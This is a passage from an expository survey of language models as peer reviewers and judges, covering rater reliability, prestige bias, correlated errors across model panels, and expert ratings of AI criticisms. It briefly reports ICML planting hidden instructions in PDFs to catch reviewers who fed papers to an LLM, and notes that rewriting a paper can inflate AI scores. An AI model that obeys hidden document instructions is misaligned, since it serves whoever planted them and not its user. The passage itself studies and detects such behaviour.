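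| The experts' shared view, T | 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.70 |

The best judges' correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 should be compared with 0.63, so they come fairly close to one expert but fall somewhat short. The difference is too small to be sure of with 50 proposals, since a single correlation of 0.56 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.33 to 0.73.

The assumptions could fail in several ways. If one expert was much more careful than the other, a single reliability figure is accurate for neither. If the two had similar training, they share some errors, which the calculation counts as part of T. The judges' errors could also be related to the experts' personal errors. And if the experts disagreed because they valued different things in a proposal, their disagreement shouldn't be treated as noise.

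Even if a judge reached 0.75, it would not be interchangeable with an expert. By assumption, an expert departs from T because of personal error, which averaging removes, so four such experts would together correlate with T at about 0.91. A model may repeat much of its error on every run, in which case averaging four runs would gain little. Using several different models helps only if their errors differ, and the five judges in the study each correlated at 0.67 to 0.78 with the average of the other four, higher than any judge's correlation with the experts. A conference that used one model throughout would also apply the same biases to every submission, whereas a reviewer with odd tastes affects only the few papers they review.

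How good a judge needs to be also depends on what its scores are used to decide. Liu and colleagues' main judge scored the trained IdeaScientist 14 points above its strongest competitor, DeepScientist, mostly because of novelty, and 1.1 points above the untrained version. In blind comparisons on 50 papers, human annotators preferred the trained system to most competitors by statistically significant margins, but its leads over DeepScientist and its own untrained version were not significant. Fifty papers are too few to rule out a real difference in either case. Still, a judge that can separate good systems from poor ones may be too crude to choose between two versions of the same system.

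All of this concerns how well a model tracks T, which includes any bias the experts share, as the shared part of the 2014 NeurIPS scores did. *Style over Substance?* likewise cautions, about its own results, that Claude Sonnet 4.6 could agree with reviewers more closely than they agree with each other and still be systematically biased towards certain kinds of language.

### Prestige bias in a language model

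In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, for bias towards certain authors. They attached invented authors to ten recent articles from the journal *PNAS* and had the model act as an editor and then as a reviewer. Each author had one of 40 names and worked at Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known public universities in the same states. They asked five separate questions and repeated every combination 50 times, which produced 402,500 answers.

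The model scored the same article lower when the author came from a little-known university, by about 1.0% when acting as editor and about 0.6% when acting as reviewer. The editor's penalty appeared in the physical, biological and social sciences, and it remained significant after Howell and colleagues corrected for multiple tests. Recommendations to reject also rose, from 6.7% to 7.2%, but the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.045). Gender and race made very little difference on their own. However, the gap in rejection recommendations between women and men was 1.6 percentage points less favourable to women at little-known universities than at famous ones, which also remained significant after correction.

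These effects are far smaller than the gap between the Nobel laureate and the early-career researcher in the finance experiment, but the two are hard to compare because every *PNAS* article had already passed review and was nowhere near rejection. Howell and colleagues expect a larger penalty for borderline papers, but tested none. They also had no human reviewers read the same manuscripts, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the model is more or less biased than people. Ten articles and one small, ageing model provide limited evidence, although Howell and colleagues cite a separate audit of nine models that found a consistent preference for highly ranked institutions.

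Nobody had trained GPT-4o-mini to match review scores for this experiment. It presumably learned to associate prestige with merit from ordinary text. When Howell and colleagues had a related model invent CVs for the same authors, it gave tenure far more often to those at famous universities, although tenure is actually more common at less research-intensive institutions. Replacing reviewers' scores with a better target would therefore not automatically remove the bias, and training on scores from reviewers who could see the authors' names might well add to it.

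A conference can reduce a model's bias toward prestige by hiding the author, because it controls exactly what the model reads, which it cannot do with people. But deleting the name may not be enough. GPT-4o-mini could identify who actually wrote six of the ten articles, apparently because earlier versions or press coverage were in its training data, and Howell and colleagues had to alter titles and abstracts until it no longer could. Hiding names also does not help with a penalty on unfamiliar topics or plain writing, because these are in the paper itself.

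### Human scores that are partly machine-made

Training a model to match reviewers' scores assumes that the scores come from humans, and this is becoming less true. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 24,661 papers in 2026 and tried two policies for reviewers. The conservative policy banned LLMs, while the permissive one allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text, but not for judging the work. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied the result with a randomised experiment and an anonymous survey of 1,486 reviewers and chairs in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*.

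Of the reviewers under the ban, 22.5% said they had used an LLM anyway. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted to at least one forbidden use. The true rates could be higher, because the survey left out reviewers the conference had already caught, and people may not confess even anonymously. Pangram, an AI-text detector, classified only 52.2% of reviews of papers under the ban as human-written, compared with 37.0% for the other papers. Such detectors often classify human text polished by an LLM as machine-written, so Pangram's figures may overstate the problem.

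ICML also checked for LLM use by hiding instructions in the PDFs that made an LLM include two randomly chosen phrases in its output. About 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban contained the phrases. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference then rejected 497 papers by 398 reviewers who had broken the rules. The check could only catch reviewers who gave the PDF to a model and kept the phrases in their review, so it missed most of the use that reviewers reported in the survey.

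The experiment gives some reassurance. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some willing reviewers to one policy or the other, and compared their reviews on 940 papers that had at least one review under each policy. Average scores differed by 0.002 on a six-point scale, with a 95% interval of about −0.07 to 0.07. In a second, larger comparison, acceptance rates were 27.0% with the ban and 26.5% without it.

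That result is about the policies, though, and many people ignored them. What it implies about LLM use depends on how much the ban changed behaviour. According to the survey, use was 69 percentage points lower under the ban, in which case the interval rules out an average effect on scores of more than about 0.1 points. According to Pangram, the share of human-written reviews among the randomised reviewers differed by only 13 points, in which case an effect of half a point would still be possible. Reviewers could also have raised some scores and lowered others to match a model's opinion, which could change the labels without changing the average.

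This makes the target circular for anyone who trains or tests evaluators. Suppose a model's scores correlate with those of independent reviewers at 0.30. If one reviewer in ten instead copies the model's score, and the mean and spread of the scores stay the same, the correlation rises to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.30, or 0.37, although the model has not improved. This example is deliberately crude, since most reviewers who used LLMs at ICML reported polishing their text or getting help to understand the paper, which need not change a score. But when two reviewers of the same paper consult the same model, their errors are no longer independent, so calculations like the one for IdeaScientist will overstate how reliable the human average is.

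Reviews from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 are almost certainly human-written, but the papers and their outcomes have been public for years, so current models may have trained on them. Models are less likely to have trained on new papers, but may have helped write the reviews. A conference could avoid both problems by paying a small group of reviewers to score new papers under supervision, though each score would cost much more than downloading an existing one.

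## Panels of language models and the errors they share

Averaging the judgments of many language models removes only the errors they make independently, and they make many of the same errors. This is a problem for using their pooled judgment as the target in place of human labels. A developer might do this because human scores are noisy and language models now help to write some of them. Models are also cheap enough for a conference to collect dozens of opinions on every paper.

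### The effective number of judges

Suppose that *n* judges score every paper, that their errors all have the same variance σ², and that the errors of any two judges correlate at *c*. In the simplest case, *c* is the share of the error variance that comes from something all the judges have in common, such as a dislike of unfamiliar topics. The error of their average score then has the variance

σ² × (c + (1 − c)/n)

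Adding judges shrinks the second term but not the first. If the judges' errors were independent, the average of *m* judges would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of judges, which is how many independent judges would do as well as the panel:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

For eight judges whose errors correlate at 0.1, this is 8/1.7, or 4.7. At 0.3 it is 8/3.1, or 2.6.

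| Correlation between errors | Eight judges | A hundred judges | Upper limit (1/c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Errors that are the same for every paper drop out of the formula, since subtracting a constant removes them. The errors that limit a panel vary from paper to paper but are the same for every judge.

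*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and five would have been equivalent to 1.96. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one pair on average.

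Choosing models from different developers barely reduced the errors they shared. Errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the three most similar pairs of models all came from different families. Most of these models are old, but newer ones may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors even when they came from different providers. Running one model many times does not solve the problem either. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found strong correlations between repeated judgments of the same item in every setting it examined, though it covered only 250 items and seven open models.

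Models may share some errors because some questions are hard for everyone. In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) found substantial agreement between models (0.498 after allowing for chance), but almost no remaining correlation after adjusting for the difficulty of each item. Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall to difficulty. The results may differ because Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, while Zinner's type of adjustment infers it from the models' own answers, so an item counts as hard if every model makes the same mistake on it. Averaging the models' answers won't fix that mistake, whether or not it is attributed to difficulty.

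### Eight models in place of a review committee

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller et al., 2026) tested panels of up to eight models on peer review. It compared the models with the recorded human judgments of 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences from 2021 to 2025. Those judgments came from four stages: independent review, rebuttal, discussion and the area chair's decision. The models were from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Kimi families.

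Individually, the models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as other humans' did, and Kimi K3's agreed best. But a panel of all eight scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors.

The formula implies, roughly, that if one model is about as accurate as one human and human errors are independent, the models' errors must correlate at 0.24 to 0.33. Even an unlimited number of similar models would then score papers no more accurately than about 3.0 to 4.2 human reviewers. (Human errors aren't fully independent, so the models' errors correlate more strongly than this, but the limit is the same.) A panel of eight models is therefore nearly as accurate as an ordinary committee of three or four reviewers, but adding more models can't improve it much.

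The panel did worse at finding problems. Its eight reviews together missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Some of these omissions may depend on how many criticisms the models give. *More Than Mimicking Reviewers* (Parsa and Rezaei, 2026) tested a system on ten papers and raised its coverage of human-raised issues from 44.9% to 78.7% by removing duplicate criticisms and asking for new ones, which took 3.6 times as many requests. It was harder to choose between the criticisms. The best possible selection of 32 criticisms from a pool of 256 kept all of the pool's coverage, which was 79.3% when weighted by seriousness, while methods given only the paper kept 40% to 44%. So models can produce most of the criticisms that human reviewers make, but they can't yet tell which of their own criticisms a human would have made.

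In a human committee, rebuttal and discussion let reviewers correct each other. Mueller and colleagues found that language models moved together through these stages and kept their shared errors. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), models that read each other's reviews gave ratings closer to each other but no closer to the human ones. Human discussion isn't obviously much better, since at NeurIPS 2021 it barely raised the correlation between the two committees' average scores.

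In the final stage, nine models each decided whether to accept or reject the papers. All nine went against the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read reviews written by other models, about twice the 5.8% when they read the human reviews. This comparison favours the human reviews, because the conference based its decisions on them.

Mueller and colleagues tried six remedies, including diversifying the models, pointing out weaknesses the panel had missed, and discouraging conformity. None of them restored independent judgment while also improving the panel's scores. Kohli tested more sophisticated ways of combining votes. The best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even when it could use the correct answers to weight the models.

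A human reviewer may add more to a panel than another model does. Eight models whose errors correlate at 0.3 are worth 2.6 independent judges. A ninth such model raises this to 2.65, while a human who is as accurate as one model, and whose errors are unrelated to the models' errors, raises it to 3.6. To reach 3.6, the human's score needs about 28% of the total weight. In a plain average of nine scores it gets 11%, and the panel is worth only 3.1. Mueller and colleagues advise against letting a panel of models score papers without a human involved, although they consider AI reviews useful for raising concerns.

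### How similar AI reviews are

Baumann and colleagues compared the text of reviews as well as the scores, since a second reviewer who writes the same things as the first adds little. They turned each review into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and wording, and measured how similar the embeddings were, with 1 as the maximum. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed 60 ICLR 2026 papers that humans had also reviewed.

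| Average similarity | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Same paper, whole review | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| Same paper, weaknesses and questions only | 0.658 | 0.835 |
| Different papers, whole review | 0.470 | 0.646 (GPT-5.1), 0.553 (Claude) |

The gap between human and AI reviews of the same paper is widest in the weaknesses and questions, where variety matters most. AI reviews of different papers resemble each other partly because the models reuse generic questions. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while no phrase appeared in even 1% of the real ICLR reviews that Baumann and colleagues sampled.

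Two models given the same prompt are bound to write somewhat alike, so the reviews that ICLR received are a useful check. An AI-text detector had classified 21% of these 75,800 reviews as fully AI-generated. Their average similarity across papers was 0.486, compared with 0.467 for the rest, and only a small difference remained among reviews of comparable length (0.480 against 0.471). Embeddings also respond to wording, so two reviews can score as similar and still criticise different things.

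The scores suggest that the models share more than a writing style. On the 60 papers, the two models' scores correlated at 0.49, two human reviewers' scores at 0.14, and a model's score and a human's at 0.15. A model's score therefore predicted a human's about as well as another human's score did, as in the larger study by Mueller and colleagues, but it predicted the other model's score much better. Correcting for the noise in single scores, with the same kind of calculation as for IdeaScientist, gives a correlation of about 0.57 between the models' shared opinion and the humans' shared opinion. This estimate is very rough because 60 papers is a small sample. If it is anywhere near right, much of the models' shared opinion differs from the human reviewers'.

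Baumann and colleagues also tested how well human and AI-generated reviews predicted ICLR's final decisions, using 8,015 papers with at least one of each. An accepted paper had a higher average score than a rejected one 82% of the time with human reviews and 71% of the time with AI reviews. Part of this gap arises because averaging more reviews reduces noise, and a paper might have three human reviews but only one AI review. Among 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the figures were 80% for human reviews and 75% for AI reviews.

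Even that comparison may be unfair to the AI reviews, because the area chairs who made the decisions had read all the reviews and may have discounted those that looked machine-written. The average of all reviews, human and AI, was the best predictor of the decisions, at 88%, but this is also partly because the chairs had read them all.

Baumann and colleagues argue that human errors are spread across reviewers with different expertise and partly cancel out, whereas AI errors are centralised. They also found that rewriting a paper can raise its AI scores without improving the research.

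### When the human reference is wrong

Both studies judge the models against human opinion, so the models may be right in some of the cases counted as shared errors. This could affect the main finding. The invented paper from earlier is worth 6, but reviewers give it 5 on average because its topic is unfamiliar. Suppose eight models don't apply this penalty and all score it at about 6. Compared with the reviewers' average, every model is a point too high on every paper about an unfamiliar topic and about right on the others, so the models' errors look strongly correlated. The reviewers' own errors look much less correlated because the average already includes the penalty they share. A study would then conclude that models share errors and humans mostly don't, when the opposite is true.

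Ratings outside peer review show a similar ambiguity. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had several models rate essays, dialogues and chatbot answers on graded scales. In all seven collections, the models agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch note that noisy labels could produce this pattern, but so could a shared tendency to score lower than the human raters because of unwritten rating conventions.

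Correcting for imperfect labels requires information that peer review lacks. Suppose that reviewers answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and that a model answers 90% correctly, with mistakes unrelated to theirs. The two agree on 74% of the questions, with both right on 72% and both wrong on 2%. Someone who knew the reviewers' accuracy could calculate the model's accuracy from this rate of agreement. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a general version of this correction, which requires known human error rates and assumes that, given the true answer, the model's mistakes are independent of the human's. Nobody knows how often reviewers are right about a paper's quality, and a model that learned from human writing may well have picked up some of their biases.

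According to Newsroom America, the main measure gives no credit for concerns that only the models raised. A panel could miss 40% of the human criticisms and still produce a more useful list than the humans did, particularly if some of those criticisms were mistaken.

The models are unlikely to be right in most of these cases, though, because they also share errors where the correct answer isn't in dispute. Kohli had the same nine models pick the better of two answers on 1,000 items, each with one choice fixed as correct. The panel was right 92.7% of the time, but the models' errors correlated at 0.44, which made the nine models equivalent to 1.99 independent ones. Some biases can be detected without any human reference, such as the preference for highly ranked institutions in the audit that Howell and colleagues cite. Adding more models with that preference would not average it away.

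Models can differ widely in how strictly they review papers. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four models review 200 published articles, and the share for which a model recommended major revision or rejection ranged from 17.5% to 100%. This doesn't show that the models' errors are independent, because a strict model and a lenient one can still rank papers in the same order.

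How much models agree also depends on the question. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used panels of three models for two tasks. In the first, the models had a record of an error planted in a paper and checked whether a review had caught it. Their verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.93, which doesn't suggest shared error, because the models could look up the answer. In the second, they had to decide whether a criticism of an unaltered paper was valid, which is the kind of question for which a developer would want a panel to replace human labels. There the correlations were only 0.32 to 0.58.

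## Scientists who rate each criticism: the study of 82 Nature-family papers

A model could aim to make criticisms that hold up when a specialist checks them, rather than to match a reviewer's score. Kim and colleagues tested this target in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of the same 82 papers. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, important and well supported. They applied the same standard to human and AI criticisms, so disagreeing with the human reviewers did not by itself lower a model's ratings.

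### How the scientists rated the reviews

The papers cover the physical, biological and health sciences. They appeared in *Nature* and its sister journals between 2020 and 2025, 73 of them in *Nature Communications*. The journals had published the original reviews. The pre-review manuscripts were also online, so the AI reviewers could read the same versions as the human reviewers.

The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each could open the paper's files, run the authors' code and search the web, except for the publishers' sites. Their instructions were to make at most five criticisms, all significant and supported by quotations. The human reviewers had no such limit, and their reviews contained 8.8 criticisms on average, compared with 4.2 in the AI reviews.

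Kim and colleagues split the human reviews into single criticisms by hand. A scientist from the paper's subfield then judged each criticism in up to three steps:

1. Is the main point correct and clearly stated? If the scientist had even a slight doubt, the criticism counted as incorrect and the rating ended there.
2. Is it significant, marginally significant (a typo, for example) or not significant? The rating ended here for criticisms that were not significant.
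3. Does the reviewer give enough evidence or reasoning?

A criticism is "fully positive" if it is correct, significant and well supported. GPT-5.2's criticisms received 442 ratings, including second opinions on some papers. Scientists judged the criticism correct in 384 of these ratings, correct and significant in 260, and fully positive in 259 (58.6%). The scientists also picked the best human reviewer of each paper. Those reviewers' criticisms received 1,139 ratings, and scientists judged the criticism correct in 1,066, correct and significant in 570, and fully positive in 544 (47.8%).

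### Better criticisms or just fewer?

The main results average over papers, so that papers with many criticisms don't count for more.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance of correct criticisms (0 to 2) | Evidence sufficient | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
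| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers' criticisms were wrong roughly twice as often as the top-rated human's, but their correct criticisms were more significant. GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated human in fully positive criticisms is statistically significant (p = 0.009), while the leads of Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro are not. All three did clearly better than the lowest-rated human.

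GPT-5.2's lead comes mostly from significance. By the counts above, the scientists found 68% of its correct criticisms significant, compared with 53% of the top-rated human's. But the prompt told the models to leave out minor points, and the human reviewers had no such instruction. A human who lists five serious problems and five typos can score at most 50%, although the typos don't make the serious points less useful.

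Kim and colleagues consider the cap of five a stricter standard for the AI reviewers, and say that averaging by paper removes the asymmetry. Averaging stops long reviews from dominating, but each review's percentage still depends on how selective the reviewer was. The ranking reverses when fully positive criticisms are counted instead, with about 5.0 per review for the top-rated human and 2.4 for GPT-5.2, although a few very long human reviews probably raise the human average.

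The scientists also compared whole reviews. They judged that GPT-5.2 matched or exceeded the top-rated human on 48.6% of papers, Claude Opus 4.5 on 32.1% and Gemini 3.0 Pro on 30.3%. They therefore preferred the best human review to GPT-5.2's on slightly more than half of the papers, even though a larger share of GPT-5.2's criticisms was fully positive. The comparison is demanding because the scientists chose the best human after reading all the reviews. They also knew which reviews came from AI, which could have biased them in either direction.

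### Criticisms that no human made

About 26% of the AI criticisms did not appear in any human review of the same paper. The scientists rated 82% of these as correct and 48% as fully positive, compared with 84% and 55% of the AI criticisms that a human had also made. The strongest argument for rating criticisms one by one is that a benchmark based on overlap with human reviews would give no credit for the unmatched criticisms, even those rated fully positive.

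Some of the extra criticisms came from work that human reviewers rarely do. In their comments, the scientists praised the AI reviewers for paying attention to statistics and reading the submitted code. One scientist admitted that they don't regularly check code because it takes too long.

Scientists most often complained that the AI reviewers didn't know what is normal in a field. GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper from CERN did not document its analysis fully enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The scientist rating this criticism agreed that the information was missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because CERN keeps such material internally and nobody expects the authors to publish it. Other criticisms were false. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, although the paper describes the correction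 and gives an equation for it.

The AI reviewers also repeated each other more often than the human reviewers did. Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from different reviews of the same paper and had GPT-5.4 decide whether both made the same point about the same thing. After correcting for GPT-5.4's error rate, they found a match in 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers and 3% of pairs from two humans.

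That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the AI reviews are shorter. Suppose two reviewers share two criticisms. If each makes four criticisms, 2 of the 16 possible pairs match (12.5%), but if each makes nine, 2 of 81 match (2.5%). Even allowing for this, the AI reviewers seem to repeat each other more. On the 53 papers with three reviews of each kind, three AI reviewers made 12.7 criticisms per paper, of which 3.1 were unique to one reviewer. Three humans made 25.8, of which 11.5 were unique, even though longer lists create more opportunities for a match.

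This affects how many AI reviewers a journal should use. Three humans produced 3.9 criticisms per paper that were fully positive and unique. Two humans and one AI reviewer also produced 3.9, with fewer poor criticisms, while three AI reviewers produced 1.8. The first AI reviewer adds much more than the third, as with model panels, whose scores are correlated.

### How often two scientists agree

The ratings are also human judgments, so they could be as noisy as the review scores they replace. To check this, Kim and colleagues had a second scientist independently rate all 908 criticisms of 27 papers.

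| Question | Criticisms | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How significant is it? (three levels) | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Is the evidence sufficient? | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Kappa and AC1 both correct for agreement by chance, using the same formula:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

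The agreement measures differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Of the 908 criticisms, both scientists called 743 correct, both called 36 incorrect, and they disagreed on 129. They therefore agreed on the correctness of 779, or 85.8%. On average, each scientist called 88.9% of the criticisms correct.

Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If each scientist rated 88.9% of the criticisms "correct" at random, they would agree on 0.889² + 0.111², or 80.3%, of them. The real scientists agreed on 85.8%, only slightly more, so kappa is (0.858 − 0.803)/(1 − 0.803), or 0.28.

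AC1 assumes that raters guess only some of the time, and that they guess less when most of their ratings fall into one category. With two categories, its estimate of chance agreement can never exceed 50%, and here it is 2 × 0.889 × 0.111, or 19.7%. AC1 is therefore (0.858 − 0.197)/(1 − 0.197), or 0.82.

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, call it a paradox that kappa can be low when raters almost always agree. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* favours AC1 because it stays closer to the percentage of agreement. Kim and colleagues also rely mainly on AC1 and describe 0.82 as "almost perfect" agreement. But that label comes from a scale for kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying that scale to AC1 because the two statistics aren't comparable.

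The low kappa also reflects real disagreement about which criticisms are wrong. When one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only 36% of the time. Their overall agreement on correctness is high largely because most criticisms are correct. They agreed more on AI criticisms (kappa 0.47) than on human ones (0.12), perhaps because the AI criticisms make more specific claims. Some of the disagreement may also be about wording, since the question asked whether the point was both correct and clearly stated, and the scientists had no training beforehand.

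### Whether it is true and whether it matters

Scientists agree more often on whether a criticism is correct than on whether it is significant. Two scientists rating the same criticism disagreed on correctness 14% of the time and, when both considered it correct, on significance 40% of the time. But significance had three possible answers, which leaves more room for disagreement, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about the same for both questions. The difference therefore doesn't show that scientists are better at recognising false criticisms than trivial ones.

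The percentages matter to a developer, though, because they show how often a label would change if someone else had rated the criticism. Most of the papers had only one rater, so their significance labels are noisy, and GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated human depends mostly on significance. Noise alone probably doesn't explain a lead based on hundreds of ratings, but a bias shared by the raters could. For example, the scientists may have rated criticisms as more significant when they came with quotations and detailed explanations, as the AI reviewers' criticisms did.

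One response is to leave significance out of the target. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* does this because significance is harder to quantify than correctness. It plants errors in papers and counts how many a model finds. But a model aligned only to correctness could do well by listing true but trivial faults, and GPT-5.2's complaint about the CERN paper might count as a success.

Correctness labels could also improve if a paper's authors had a chance to answer the criticisms. *CoCoReviewBench*, a benchmark of 3,900 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, uses the discussions between reviewers, authors and chairs to filter out unreliable reviews. Kim and colleagues excluded the authors' replies, so their scientists judged each criticism without them.

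Even perfect ratings of this kind would leave out much of what editors want from a review. The scientists rated only criticisms that a reviewer had made, so a serious error that every reviewer missed had no effect on the results. They also didn't rate praise or recommendations. All 82 papers were eventually published, so the study can't show whether a model would recognise a paper that deserved rejection.

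### PeerReview Bench

The ratings took almost ten minutes per criticism, which is too slow for testing every new model. Kim and colleagues therefore used them to build PeerReview Bench, an automatic benchmark covering 78 of the papers. It measures recall, the share of the fully positive human criticisms that a model also makes, and precision, the share of the model's own criticisms that an AI judge considers fully positive. The overall score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either of them is low. These were some of the results as of May 2026, with at most five criticisms per paper:

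| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.5% | 38.4% | 50.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5% | 39.0% | 50.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.8% | 35.5% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 32.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 53.4% | 37.7% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | 26.6% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.6% | 13.9% | 22.6% |

The newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models all scored lower than their predecessors, although the two Claude models are practically tied. The cap on criticisms partly explains the low recall. Half of the papers have eight or more human criticisms to match, and GPT-5.4 made only 3.6 per paper on average. When Kim and colleagues raised its limit to 15, it averaged 7.4, and its recall rose to 42.3% without loss of precision. CMU Paper Reviewer's *Expert Annotation Study*, a summary on the website of the team's reviewing tool, lists this as the tool's best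 configuration, with an F1 of 58.6%.

The precision figures depend on an AI judge whose standard may differ from the scientists'. Kim and colleagues tested three models as judges on the 908 criticisms with two ratings. On significance, each model's ratings matched the scientists' about as often as the scientists' ratings matched each other, at 54% to 65%. But the models' ratings matched one another 85% to 89% of the time, so the models seem to share a standard that the scientists don't.

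The AI judge also rates criticisms more favorably than the scientists do, and the difference varies widely between models. The scientists rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as fully positive, while its precision on the benchmark is 88.9%. The corresponding figures are 53.1% and 75.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 50.2% and 53.4% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The benchmark used new reviews of slightly fewer papers, but that seems unlikely to explain why the gap is 29 points for GPT-5.2 and 3 for Gemini 3.0 Pro.

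Some of the judge's generosity may come from its prompt, under which even undefined labels in a figure typically count as a significant problem. The judge may also accept criticisms more readily when they use technical language. Among GPT-5.4's mistakes as a judge, Kim and colleagues found 13 criticisms that it had accepted and both scientists had rejected, and AI reviewers had written ten of them. Training a model to improve its precision on this benchmark could therefore align it more closely with the AI judge than with the scientists.

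## Authors, editors and other AI models as judges of reviews

Specialists take a long time to rate every criticism in a review. Asking a judge which of two reviews of the same paper is better is much quicker, and developers can train a model directly on the answers. Researchers have used three kinds of judge for this: other AI models, journal editors, and the reviewed papers' own authors. In recent studies, AI models and editors mostly preferred AI reviews, while authors preferred AI reviews in one large survey and human reviews in a smaller one. All three kinds of judge have biases, some of them large enough to measure.

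### Claude against paid reviewers

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reports the most one-sided result. It compares reviews by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 human reviews of 124 manuscripts. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on academics' drafts before submission to a journal. Reviewers read the whole manuscript without knowing who wrote it. They are told to help the author revise, not to judge whether the paper suits a particular journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated the quality of their review as high or very high, so these reviewers were probably better than ordinary unpaid ones.

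Claude reviewed each manuscript under two conditions. In the "matched" condition, it got the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools. In the "tuned" condition, it got a prompt written for an AI model and could search the web, which it did an average of 12.4 times per review. King and Worthington wrote this prompt before any judging began and left the judging criteria out of it.

The main judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes how it ranked each pair of reviews overall, compared them in up to seven areas (such as methods, framing and sources), and rated each review from 0 to 10. GPT-5.5 saw every pair in both orders, and a review won only if it was preferred both times. This kept a review from winning just because it was shown first.

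GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in 132 of the 134 pairs and the human review in none. In the other two, its choice depended on the order of the reviews. One chart in the paper appears to show 134 wins out of 134, a discrepancy noted in EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). King and Worthington report that in the separate areas, the AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs.

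Three former editors of leading journals also judged ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews each. They didn't know that one review in each pair came from an AI model, and they chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. The 95% interval for that share is roughly 70% to 95%, which understates the uncertainty because only three people made the judgments.

### Does an AI judge simply like AI reviews?

In *Is AI review better than human review?*, the computational biologist Heng Li (2026) thinks that King and Worthington chose the wrong judges. Li objects to GPT-5.5 because AI models think alike. The perfect score makes this objection more serious, because a program that only detected AI-written text, without assessing the science, would also pick the AI review in nearly every pair.

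King and Worthington anticipated part of this objection. They chose a judge from a different developer and ran several checks:

- They rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. According to Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, the AI reviews kept their advantage.
- They compared only reviews of similar length, and the AI reviews again kept their advantage.
- They gave GPT-5.5 the full manuscript, since it had made the original overall ranking from the two reviews alone. It still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs.
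- They compared the claims in each review with the manuscript. In the matched condition, 57 of 1,039 assessments of AI claims found an error (5.5%), compared with 152 of 956 for the human reviews (15.9%).

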